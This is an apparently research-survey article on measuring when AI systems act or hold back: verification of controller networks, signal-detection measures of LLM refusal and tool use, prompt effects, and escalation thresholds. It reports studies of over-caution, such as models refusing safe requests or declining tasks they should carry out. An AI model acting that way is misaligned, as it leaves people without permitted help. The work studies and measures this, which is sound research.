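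None of these results is a threshold, but a tester could get one from property 6 by lowering the 12,000 ft limit until the proof fails. The result would be the distance beyond which the network never turns needlessly in that kind of encounter. The lookup table that the networks are meant to reproduce could supply the reference threshold. Repeating the query is more practical than it was in 2017, when the original checks took from seconds to days and some never finished. The 2023 verification competition gave tools 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu queries (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*).

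Another property shows why a counterexample still needs interpretation. If the other aircraft is at least 17 km away and much slower, "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score of the five advisories. Katz and colleagues tested this on 36 networks that handle cases where the previous advisory was a turn, and found violations in 35. The violations turned out to be acceptable because these networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The networks are over-cautious if judged by distance alone, but not if the standard includes consistent advice. The point at which ACAS Xu gives the all-clear also depends on its previous advisory, so testers have to state that advisory like any other fixed input.

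A single counterexample doesn't show how common violations are, so *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) counts them. For one ACAS Xu network, it gives a provable lower bound of 2.35% on the share of the region that violates this property. This is a share of possible inputs, and the share of real flights could be much higher or lower.

### Mapping where a policy acts

Verifiers can also map a policy's actions across a region. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) adds a final layer to the network for each action, whose output is negative where the network chooses that action and positive where it doesn't. The paper's program, MOSAIC, bounds this output over a box of inputs. If the bounds share a sign, the program keeps the box. Otherwise it halves the box along its longest side and tries again, down to a chosen precision. For the action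 "wait", this would produce boxes where the policy always waits and boxes where it never does. The boundary between caution and action would run through the small undecided boxes between them.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two controllers, each with three layers of 64 neurons. One balances a pendulum and has two inputs, and the other balances a pole on a moving cart and has four. Neither has a cautious option. The researchers used the boxes to bound the risk of failure within seven time steps when each action had a 20% chance of happening twice. This took about 50 minutes and up to 225,000 boxes for the pendulum, and about 30 minutes and 75,000 for the cart.

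Boxes fit a sloping boundary poorly. A more flexible method approximates the preimage of an action, the set of all inputs that lead to it. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) starts from the same linear bounds that verifiers use. Wherever a lower bound on the score difference is positive, the real difference must be positive too. The linear bounds therefore define a polytope, a shape with flat sides, that lies entirely inside the preimage. The method adjusts the values of α to make the polytope as large as possible, then splits the region where the estimated gap between the polytope and the preimage is largest and repeats the process on the parts.

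*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends this method with an outer approximation that is certain to contain the whole preimage, so the real boundary must lie between the inner and outer shapes. The table shows its results for four kinds of controller, giving the volume of each shape as a share of the preimage. The results for the last three use the largest input region tested.

| Controller | Inputs | Hidden layers | Inner shape | Outer shape | Total time |
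|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS, aircraft collision avoidance (average of nine networks) | 4, one of them fixed | 1 × 21 neurons | 91% | 104% | 12 s |
| Cartpole, pole on a cart | 4 | 2 × 64 | 76% | 125% | 42 s |
| Lunarlander, spacecraft landing | 8 | 2 × 64 | 75% | 125% | 149 s |
| Dubinsrejoin, aircraft joining a formation | 8 | 2 × 256 | 75% | 124% | 631 s |

An exact method took nearly 1.8 hours for VCAS and divided the preimage into 131 polytopes, while PREMAP's inner shape used 15. PREMAP also improved on the 2023 program, which covered only 57.6% of the largest Dubinsrejoin preimage after 21 minutes. But PREMAP still locates the boundaries in the last three rows only loosely. For Cartpole, the zone between the inner and outer shapes is half as large as the preimage. The percentages are estimated by random sampling, but the guarantee that the inner shape lies inside the preimage and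 the outer shape contains it does not depend on sampling.

VCAS is the only one of the four with a cautious response. It advises climbs and descents instead of turns, and the preimage in the table is the set of encounters in which it declares the aircraft clear of conflict. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues chose a region where they considered "clear of conflict" the correct advisory. In this region, the first aircraft is climbing, the other is up to 8,000 ft below it and descending, and they have up to 40 s before they lose horizontal separation. PREMAP took 5.6 s to prove that the network gives the correct advisory in at least 90.8% of the region.

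The network therefore gives needless alerts in at most 9.2% of the region. The true share may be much smaller, because the program stopped as soon as it passed its target of 90%. The region also includes cases where the aircraft are at almost the same altitude with no time left, and where an alert may be justified. To measure over-caution, a tester would have to exclude those cases and let the program run longer.

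Methods that accept a small risk of error are faster still. In a comparison by Marzari and colleagues, one such method, RF-ProVe, covered 90% of the Dubinsrejoin preimage in 66 s with an error of 0.3%, while PREMAP took 656 s to cover 79% without error. An error of that size would rarely matter when estimating over-caution.

### One decision or a whole flight

The queries so far concern a single decision, so they cannot distinguish a car that waits for one time step and loses almost no time from a car that waits at every step and never gets through. A verifier also needs a model of how the policy's actions change the situation to tell these cases apart.

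In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) applied formal verification to VerticalCAS, a system with nine advisories about climbing and descending. They divided the possible encounters into 3.65 million cells and used Reluplex to find which advisories the networks could give in each cell. This took 32.8 million queries and 175 hours of processor time. They then calculated which cells could follow from which, second by second, over the last 40 s before the aircraft met.

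The aircraft provably always stay at least 100 ft apart vertically when they meet, provided that the other aircraft flies level and the pilot responds within certain limits. If the pilot may react up to three seconds late, the proof fails, because the system can keep reversing its advice while the pilot follows the old advice. Forbidding more than one reversal restores the guarantee.

Such a proof shows that a system is cautious enough, but a system that sounded an alert in every encounter could pass it too. Julian and Kochenderfer's other example is more useful for studying over-caution, because the policy has to finish a task. A car with a weak engine must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top. They proved that it gets there from every starting position, even with disturbances of up to a quarter of the engine's full force. In simulations with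 the worst possible disturbances, the car succeeded whenever they were below half the engine's full force. The guarantee covers less than the car can do, partly because the method assumes that any action the policy could take somewhere in a cell could be taken anywhere in that cell.

Testing 100 random points in each of the 341,523 cells missed only one of the 344,127 combinations of cell and action that the verifier ReluVal found. ReluVal was faster, taking 73 s against 173 s for sampling. Another verifier, Reluplex, took 16 hours and, because of its numerical tolerance, reported three extra actions that occur just outside the cell boundaries. For a network this small, sampling would have given almost the same map, and the main benefit of verification was knowing that nothing else was missing.

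### What limits the search

Checking whether a ReLU network violates a property is NP-hard, and the number of regions a verifier must examine can grow exponentially. Computing the exact size of the violating region is harder still. In practice, the difficulty depends less on the number of parameters than on how many ReLUs can switch on or off within the input region being checked. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list an image classifier with 138 million parameters among the benchmarks, but its queries cover only disturbances to the pixels of particular images. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters, and their queries cover large parts of the input space. A threshold search is more like the ACAS Xu queries, because it has to cover the whole range over which the policy might switch.

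The winning tool in 2025, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. A July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues also found that it scaled well on learned controllers. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu but differed on the other control tasks.

The number of inputs matters as well. Halving every input's range once produces 2ᵈ regions for d inputs, which is 32 for ACAS Xu and about 10²³⁶ for a small 784-pixel image. Splitting on ReLUs avoids this particular growth. With images, though, almost all combinations of pixel values look like noise, so a verifier that searches a large region of them may find a "needless stop" in a picture that no camera would take.

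One way around this is to place an image generator in front of the network. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle at that distance. In another, a similar generator feeds a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A tester could combine these ideas to find the distance at which a driving network stops the car. The search would then have five inputs instead of thousands, but the proof would apply only to pictures the generator can produce.

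Policies with memory have a similar problem, because their decisions depend on an internal state that builds up over time. Marzari and colleagues note that standard methods can't determine which internal states could arise. These methods may therefore report violations that no sequence of events would cause, or fail to prove a property that holds in practice.

Many methods, including MOSAIC, also assume that the policy is deterministic. A policy that chooses randomly between acting and waiting, using a softmax of their two scores, is still easy to handle. Its probability of acting is one half exactly where the scores are equal, so a verifier can look for the same sign change in f. With three or more actions, the condition involves a sum of exponentials, which is harder to bound. If the randomness comes from the environment, the verifier also needs a model of the environment.

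### Why language models remain out of reach

Exact search still can't find the thresholds of widely used language models, which have billions of parameters. Marzari and colleagues list transformers, the type of network behind these models, as an open problem. Transformers contain operations that don't break down into linear pieces as ReLUs do, and they take histories of varying length. One benchmark in the 2025 competition consisted of image-classifying transformers that its designers had simplified to make verification feasible. These had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the queries allowed each colour value to change by only 1/255. Two other benchmarks included vision transformers in larger networks, but those networks had only four or five inputs. The competition's sentence classifier had about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs.

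Even a much faster verifier would need a suitable region to search. Requests are made of separate words or word fragments, and ten free positions with 50,000 choices each allow about 10⁴⁷ requests. A verifier could instead search a region of the continuous numbers that represent words inside the network, but many points in that region correspond to no text.

The output condition is also difficult to state. ACAS Xu chooses "clear of conflict" in one step, whereas a language model writes a refusal one word fragment at a time, and each fragment influences the next. A refusal can take many forms, and some begin like an answer. The query would therefore have to cover the whole writing process and define refusal precisely. Until someone solves these problems, testers have to estimate language models' thresholds from sampled responses.

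## Separating reluctance to act from failure to tell cases apart

Sampled responses show how often a policy holds back, but not why. The policy may be unable to tell situations that warrant action from those that don't, or it may tell them apart well but require a lot of evidence before it acts. Both problems affect refusal rates and accuracy scores, so neither measure separates them. Fixing the first problem requires the policy to learn to distinguish these situations, while fixing the second only requires it to act more readily.

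Signal detection theory separates reluctance to act from failure to tell cases apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) write in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that it applies to any area of psychology in which people must distinguish two types of stimulus. The theory assumes that each case provides a noisy amount of evidence for acting, which is higher on average when action is warranted. The policy acts whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed level.

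Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the average evidence in the two kinds of case, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the level of evidence at which the policy starts to act, measured from the midpoint between the two averages.

Testers can't observe the evidence, but they can estimate both quantities from two rates. The hit rate H is how often the policy acts when it should, and the false-alarm rate FA is how often it acts when it shouldn't. Then

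d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A positive c means that the policy is cautious.

### Three policies with the same accuracy

Suppose a cautious policy acts in 40% of the cases that warrant action and in 10% of those that don't. Since z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, its d′ is 1.03 and its c is +0.77. The table compares this policy with two other invented ones. Balanced accuracy is the percentage of correct decisions in each kind of case, averaged over the two kinds.

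| Policy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.03 | +0.77 |
| Bold | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Neutral | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0 |

The cautious and bold policies tell the cases apart equally well but make opposite mistakes. Setting either policy's criterion to zero would give it a hit rate of 0.70, a false-alarm rate of 0.30 and a balanced accuracy of 0.70, the highest it can reach by changing the criterion alone. A balanced accuracy of 0.90 would require a d′ of at least 2.56. Changing the neutral policy's criterion would not help, so that policy can improve only by discriminating better.

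The language models Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini resemble the first two policies. They had nearly the same balanced accuracy on the tool-calling test When2Call, but Dong and colleagues measured a c of +0.76 for Gemma and −0.64 for Phi.

A positive c isn't necessarily a mistake. If both kinds of case are equally common and wrongly acting costs k times as much as wrongly holding back, the best criterion is

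c = ln(k) / d′

When k = 2 and d′ = 1.03, the best criterion is +0.67, so the cautious policy would be close to ideal and the bold one far from it. Doubling d′ would lower the best criterion to +0.34, because a policy that discriminates better needs less caution. Like a threshold, a criterion therefore has to be compared with a reference value.

Both formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in each kind of case. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* describes this as the standard model, but a single pair of rates isn't enough to test it. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 make z infinite, so researchers commonly add half a response to each count and one to each total. Ten hits out of ten, for example, become 10.5 out of 11.

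The sign of c depends on which response the researchers count. Studies of refusal usually count refusing a harmful request as a hit and refusing a harmless one as a false alarm, so a positive c means that a model is reluctant to refuse. Counting compliance instead would reverse the sign of c but leave d′ unchanged, since z(1 − p) = −z(p). The "refusal threshold" in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* is c with refusal as the counted response. Gondil also reports d′ and c but counts a model's prediction that it will refuse, so a negative c in that study means that the model predicts refusal too readily, whether or not it then refuses.

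### Computing the evidence for acting

Most tests of when to act label each case only as "act" or "don't act". The criterion c measured on such a test depends on the cases in it, so a c of +0.5 may not represent the same degree of caution on one test as on another. Dong and colleagues designed FLIPACT, released in October 2026, to put every question on a single scale with a fixed zero.

Each question describes something in an abnormal state, such as a room that is too dry, and states the goal of returning it to normal. It then names a tool and asks whether using it is "a wise choice in this situation". The model has to answer Yes or No.

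A rule calculates the right answer. The state is a whole number v, where 0 is normal and the words "slightly", "very" and "dangerously" stand for 1, 2 and 3 steps away from normal. A tool moves the state by μ steps in the direction δ, which is +1 or −1. The evidence score is the number of steps by which the tool brings the state closer to normal:

ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The right answer is Yes if ΔU is above zero and No otherwise. In a very dry room, v is −2. A humidifier adds two steps of moisture, which brings v to 0, so ΔU = 2 − 0 = +2 and the answer is Yes. In a dangerously wet room, v is +3 and the humidifier raises v to +5, so ΔU = 3 − 5 = −2 and the answer is No.

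The researchers combine two tools and two states into a group of four questions, which they call a quad:

| State of the room | Humidifier (adds 2) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry (v = −2) | Yes (ΔU = +2) | No (ΔU = −3) |
| Dangerously wet (v = +3) | No (ΔU = −2) | Yes (ΔU = +3) |

All four questions require the same knowledge about the tools. A model that has learned what a humidifier does but does not use the state of the room gives the same answer in both rows, so one of its answers must be wrong.

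The main set has 1,880 questions, 840 of which belong to complete quads. Every situation has equal numbers of Yes and No answers, so the situation alone doesn't reveal the answer. The tools affect temperature, light, moisture, electrical power, how firmly parts hold together, or whether something is open or sealed.

The tools' directions and magnitudes are the most doubtful part of the scale because language models assigned them. Another model rated 150 of the tools again, giving the same magnitude for 67% and differing by one step on the rest. When Dong and colleagues added errors at this rate to their data, every model's criterion moved towards acting, so such errors can't explain why a model appears cautious.

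### Cautious on average, with no gradual rise

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, all but five with reasoning switched off. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to the share of Yes answers at each evidence score. They used the curve's slope as a measure of discriminability and the score where the curve crosses one half, τ, as the criterion. The correct answer changes at a score of zero, so τ is also the offset of the model's threshold from the correct one.

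Of the 39 models without reasoning, 21 had a well-determined τ within the scale's limits of −3 and +3. It was positive in 18 of the 21, so these models answered Yes less often than the rule warrants. For 16 models, the whole confidence interval was above zero. Another six models had a τ beyond the scale, four on the cautious side and two on the bold side. The remaining 12 separated good actions from bad ones too weakly or irregularly to have a usable τ.

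A model's size doesn't determine its criterion. Mistral released two versions of its 24-billion-parameter Small model in the first half of 2025. The earlier version has a τ of +2.18 and the later one −1.10, though their accuracy on FLIPACT is similar, at 0.61 and 0.64.

Reasoning made some models less cautious. It moved τ significantly towards zero in four of the models run with and without reasoning. For Qwen3.5-27B, τ fell from +2.67 to +1.57, with almost no change in slope. Reasoning significantly increased the slope only in models with four billion parameters or fewer.

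The response curves don't have the shape that the logistic fit assumes. The table shows the median share of Yes answers for the 21 models.

| ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of Yes answers | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The share jumps between −1 and 0 and is roughly flat on either side. No model was reliably more likely to answer Yes at +3 than at +1. The models therefore respond to whether a tool works in the right direction, but not to how much it helps.

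The jump also comes one step too early. All the questions with a score of 0 involve a slight overshoot, such as an ice bath for someone who is only slightly hot, and the models approved of these tools about as often as helpful ones. When nothing needed fixing, they approved of far fewer actions, only 8% at the median. The models therefore accept small overshoots too often, even though they also reject too many tools that would help.

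### When the curve never reaches one half

After smoothing to remove dips, the share of Yes answers stays below one half at every score in 9 of the 21 models. The logistic fit still returns a τ for these nine models, but they have no caution threshold on this scale. Their answers are flat across the helpful scores, so stronger evidence of the same kind would probably not change them. A τ of +2.9 for such a model therefore doesn't mean that it would approve of a tool half the time if the tool brought the state 2.9 steps closer to normal.

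The sign of τ is still informative for these models. If a model approves of fewer than half the helpful actions and even fewer of the harmful ones, z is negative for both rates, so c is positive. The model is therefore cautious by this measure, whatever the shape of its curve.

The exact value of τ is hard to interpret for the other models too, because their answers don't rise gradually towards one half. Dong and colleagues found that τ almost perfectly follows a formula based on the two rates:

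τ ≈ −0.09 + 3.22 × c/d′

Suppose two models both have a c of 0.5, but one has a d′ of 1.0 and the other has a d′ of 0.6. The first has a τ of about +1.5 and the second +2.6. The second model appears more cautious only because it discriminates less well. This partly explains why τ moves towards zero as models in the same family grow, since larger models usually discriminate better. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign of τ and the order in which it ranks the models.

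Whether the models are over-cautious also depends on the rule. The researchers didn't put the questions to people, and the rule ignores side effects. Under the rule, for example, using a rivet gun on a very loose joint counts as wise. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B answers No. A person might also answer No, preferring to tighten the joint rather than fasten it permanently. If people rejected many of the "helpful" tools, some of the apparent over-caution would be sound judgement.

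### Saying No to both questions

A model may also answer No because it favours that word. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examined this kind of bias with more than 37,975 variations of survey-style questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the earlier study found language models lean towards No in English, whereas people tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. In its own tests, some models strongly favoured Yes and others No.

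Dong and colleagues checked for this bias by reversing their question. Asked whether using the tool is "a mistake", a model that approves has to answer No. If a model's answers depend only on the situation, its τ should stay the same. If it simply prefers No, it will look cautious under the original wording and bold under the reversed one. The researchers therefore write the two results as

τ (original) = τ_d + b

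τ (reversed) = τ_d − b

Here τ_d is the criterion with the preference for the word "No" removed, and b is the strength of that preference. For Qwen3.5-9B, τ is about +3.4 under the original wording and −2.7 on average under three reversed wordings. This gives τ_d = +0.3 and b = +3.0, so almost all of the model's apparent caution comes from a preference for "No".

Of the 16 models tested this way, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-4-32B showed the same pattern. Seven others stayed cautious under all three reversed wordings. The last five gave mixed or partly unusable results, though their average τ_d was positive.

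A preference for the word No doesn't explain all of the caution. JEV, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns the probability that a statement is true instead of writing an answer, so a preference for one word can't affect its results. It was still cautious, with a τ of +1.35, and its responses also jumped between −1 and 0.

### A different criterion on every test

If τ measured a general tendency towards caution, a model that is cautious on FLIPACT should also be cautious elsewhere. Dong and colleagues compared 18 models on four other tests of when to act. BFCL tests whether a model calls a function when one fits the request, and When2Call tests whether it chooses a tool call over asking for details or declining. In QuestBench, the model must judge whether it has enough information to solve a problem, and in When2Tool, whether it would need a tool.

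| Test | Correlation of FLIPACT slope with d′ | Correlation of τ with c |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL | +0.70 | +0.51 |
| QuestBench | +0.69 | −0.02 |
| When2Call | +0.67 | −0.01 |
| When2Tool | +0.02 | +0.19 |

Models that discriminated well on FLIPACT usually did so on three of the other tests, but the models' criteria hardly carried over from FLIPACT to the other tests. The correlation between criteria was close to zero on two tests, and the +0.19 on When2Tool was not significant. The +0.51 on BFCL falls to +0.21 without the three models with the lowest τ.

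Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have τ values of opposite sign on When2Call, but both are cautious on FLIPACT, with τ values of +2.91 and +1.85 respectively. The driving agents' caution also varied by situation, since they stopped at blocked corridors but not for oncoming cars.

The explanation may be partly statistical, because eighteen models is a small sample and most of their FLIPACT criteria are close together, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The available responses also matter. On When2Call, JEV had a very bold c of −1.15 when it judged whether a tool call was right. When it could choose between calling, asking and declining, its c moved to +0.02, and it asked in most of the cases where it should have.

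### Moving the criterion

Dong and colleagues also tried to make models act more readily without changing how well they tell cases apart. They first used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations as it runs. They derived the pattern from the difference between the activations that precede the model's own Yes and No answers. On When2Call, steering lowered c in all five models they examined most closely. The effect was small in two of them, and in each of those two it failed one of the follow-up checks.

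The researchers then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, a form of distillation. This made the shift permanent. In Gemma-3-12b, for example, τ fell from +2.17 to +0.30, while the slope stayed at about 0.36. No model's slope changed significantly, although the data for two of the four were too noisy to rule out a meaningful change. Imitating a copy steered in a random direction had little effect.

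The distilled models also acted more readily on six other tests. Balanced accuracy rose by one to six points in all ten cases where the model had started out cautious. In the 13 cases where it had started out bold, balanced accuracy either barely changed or fell, by almost ten points at most. The invented policies would behave the same way, since a push towards acting moves the cautious one closer to zero and the bold one further away.

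Much of the shift on FLIPACT was a new preference for the word Yes. After distillation, Qwen3-8B's approval rate rose by 30 percentage points under the original wording but fell by 11 points under the reversed wordings. Distillation also had effects beyond this preference. On two tests without a Yes or No answer, two distilled models shifted more than models trained only to favour Yes.

The distillation experiments also show that d′ can be misleading when its assumptions fail. On QuestBench, the d′ of Qwen3-8B appeared to rise by 0.72, but a measure that doesn't depend on the criterion fell by about 0.01. The two kinds of case had unequal spreads, so moving the criterion alone was enough to change d′.

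Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised accuracy on new FLIPACT questions by 17 to 24 points and made the slope much steeper, but it didn't consistently improve discriminability on the other tests.

### What a system prompt changes

Most people who deploy a language model can't alter its weights or activations, but they can write a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested how such prompts affect refusals. They wrote prompts in eight families, each with its own priority:

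- answering directly
- refusing unsafe requests
- asking when the user's intent is unclear
- relying on evidence
- following higher-ranking instructions
- ignoring instructions inside quoted or retrieved text
- giving safe partial help
- treating harmful text only as material to analyse

Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague refusal prompt might only tell the model to be "safety-first". An explicit one stated when to refuse, and the clearest kind also explained what to do in doubtful cases. Each level had three wordings, which made 72 prompts in total.

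The November 2026 study covers 13 models. Ten of them, all open-weight, received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth count refusal as the response, so a lower c in their paper means more refusal. The figures below have the opposite sign, so a higher c means more caution.

Averaged over the models, c was −0.55 with the "answer" prompts and −0.30 with the "refuse" prompts. All 13 models refused more readily with the "refuse" prompts. Clearer instructions also raised c, from −0.51 for vague prompts to −0.44 for explicit ones and −0.36 for those that also covered doubtful cases, but d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41, with no significant differences.

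The prompt family affected discriminability (d′) less than it affected the criterion (c). It accounted for 8% of the variation in d′ that remained after allowing for the model and the clarity level, compared with 29% for c. Among the d′ values the researchers single out, the highest is 2.46, for the "answer" prompts, and the lowest is 2.25, for the "evidence" prompts.

These shifts correspond to modest changes in refusal rates. A model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average, would refuse 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones at the average criterion for "answer" prompts. At the criterion for "refuse" prompts, it would refuse 82% and 7%, making fewer errors on unsafe requests but more on safe ones. Raising d′ from 2.25 to 2.46 at a fixed criterion would reduce both kinds of error, by about three percentage points for unsafe requests and one for safe ones. The choice of model affected both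 measures far more than the prompt did.

The negative values of c don't show that the models lack caution, because the analysis counts only outright refusals. Questions to the user, which made up roughly a third of all responses in the wider study, count as non-refusals. The labels are also imperfect, having been assigned by a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that didn't see the requests. A human rater who checked 105 responses agreed with the final label for 72 of them. Of the 21 responses the rater considered refusals, 18 were labeled that way, but so were six that the rater considered safe partial help.

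The results for the three proprietary models, GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, come from only 28 to 30 requests each. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were unsafe. With three wordings, this gives each model 24 responses to unsafe requests under each combination of prompt family and clarity. If a model refuses all 24, changing a single response lowers its d′ by about 0.5. The overall d′ values of 3.14, 2.88 and 4.08 average over many prompts, but they still depend on the same few requests, so they can't reliably rank the three models. The finding about prompts is more secure, because when Gupta and Tanwisuth limited all 13 models to the 28 shared requests, prompt family still explained much more of the variation in c (22%) than in d′ (6%).

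*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should decline or ask about. With the sign of c again reversed so that positive values indicate caution, none of the models was cautious on average. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 told the cases apart about equally well (d′ = 1.78 and 1.73), but GPT-5.5 leaned towards acting (c = −0.47), while Opus was almost neutral (c = −0.01). Prompts can also change how readily an agent uses its tools.

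The researchers then told three of the models to check each request for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools before acting and, if a check failed, to refuse or ask a question.

| Model | c before | c after | d′ before | d′ after | Both tasks in a pair right, before | Both right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.85 | −0.24 | 1.49 | 1.90 | 40% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.76 | −0.40 | 1.32 | 1.80 | 37% | 58% |
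| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.01 | +0.65 | 1.73 | 1.77 | 59% | 51% |

As with distillation, the result depended on the starting point. The two bold models improved, while Opus became too cautious and declined or questioned 41% of the tasks it should have carried out, up from 19%.

Unlike most of the prompts in the refusal study, this one also clearly raised d′ in two models. It names specific problems to look for, which may help a model recognise them. But the researchers wrote it knowing which kinds of problem their test contained, so it may help less with unanticipated problems. A milder prompt, which just told the agent it could ask or decline, made all three models more cautious but left DeepSeek's d′ almost unchanged at 1.35.

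## When language-model agents hand a decision to a person

An agent that checks with a person before acting can avoid mistakes, but each check takes up someone's time. The harm from a mistake and the time a check takes determine a reference threshold, which is the minimum probability of being right at which the agent should act alone.

### The cost rule

Suppose a wrong action costs c_w, handing over costs c_l and a correct action costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w. Acting is therefore cheaper than handing over when

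(1 − p)c_w < c_l, or p > 1 − c_l/c_w

If a mistake is four times as bad as a handover, the agent should act only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. The threshold is 50% if a mistake is twice as bad, and 98% if it is 50 times as bad.

Organisations can often estimate the costs of human review and of mistakes. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculates the cost of human review in content moderation by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly rate. A three-minute check at $20 an hour costs $1, so if a mistake costs $4, the confidence threshold for acting without review is 75%.

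The rule is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the ratio behind Chow's rule in a form that allows for correct answers that cost something. With c_r as the cost of a correct answer and c_l as the cost of declining, the ratio is

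(c_l − c_r)/(c_w − c_r)

The system declines if the probability of its most likely class is below one minus this ratio. When c_r is zero, this is the same rule as above.

The system doesn't need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2, where the system should accept the positive class whenever its probability exceeds 0.8, so the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

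Errors that move an estimate across the threshold do matter. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A constant bias has a simple effect. If an agent overestimates its chance of being right by μ, it acts when p + μ exceeds the threshold, so its effective threshold is

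1 − c_l/c_w − μ

At a cost ratio of 4, an agent should act once its chance of success reaches 75%. An agent that overestimates its chance by 10 percentage points starts acting at 65%. When its true chance is 70%, it acts even though acting costs 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times as much as handing over. An agent that underestimates its chance by 10 points waits until 85%, and its behavior looks the same as that of an agent that knows its own accuracy but exaggerates the cost of mistakes.

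The rule also assumes that the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior agent that can pass its task to a senior agent, and the senior agent is right with probability q. If the junior agent needs no further work to finish the task, its threshold is q − c_l/c_w. With a cost ratio of 4, the threshold is 75% when the senior agent is always right and 65% when q = 0.9, because an unreliable adviser is less worth consulting. The threshold rises again if finishing the task alone would take a lot of work.

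### The accuracy at which models stop asking

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured such thresholds in eight language models. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. The correct answers came from records of human decisions, so when a model handed a decision to a person, that person was right by definition.

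Most prompts included a simple rule and how often it held, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The experiment varied this stated accuracy across a range of values. The model first made a prediction, then saw its own answer and chose whether to implement it or escalate the decision to a person. Each condition had 250 scenarios.

The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as the model's threshold. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio that would justify each threshold, 1/(1 − threshold).

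| Model | Threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

Model size alone doesn't predict the threshold. GPT-5-mini acted as if a mistake were about twice as bad as a handover, and the smaller GPT-5-nano as if it were 11 times as bad, so the larger model was less cautious. In the Qwen family, the larger model was more cautious by 25 points.

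These prompts didn't mention costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. A cost ratio of 4 requires a threshold of 75%. GPT-5-mini's threshold is 22 points below that, and Llama 4 Maverick's is 17 points above it. Maverick's would be almost exactly right at a ratio of 12.

In a fifth set of tasks, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, the six models tested handed 68% to 100% of decisions to a person, and the stated accuracy made little difference.

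### What a threshold above 100% means

The last two thresholds in the table are extrapolations, because no prediction can be right more than 100% of the time. A straight-line fit can give a threshold above 100% for a model whose actual threshold is ordinary, so these values don't necessarily mean that the models would hand over more than half of their decisions even if they were certain to be right.

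Suppose a model is given ten stated accuracies from 60% to 96%, in steps of four points. It always hands the decision to a person at accuracies up to 92% and always acts at 96%, so its threshold is between those two values. The best-fitting straight line for nine escalation rates of 100% and one of 0% falls by only 1.4 points per point of accuracy and crosses 50% at an accuracy of 107%. Because that crossing is above 100%, only the raw rates can distinguish this model from one that always hands over the decision.

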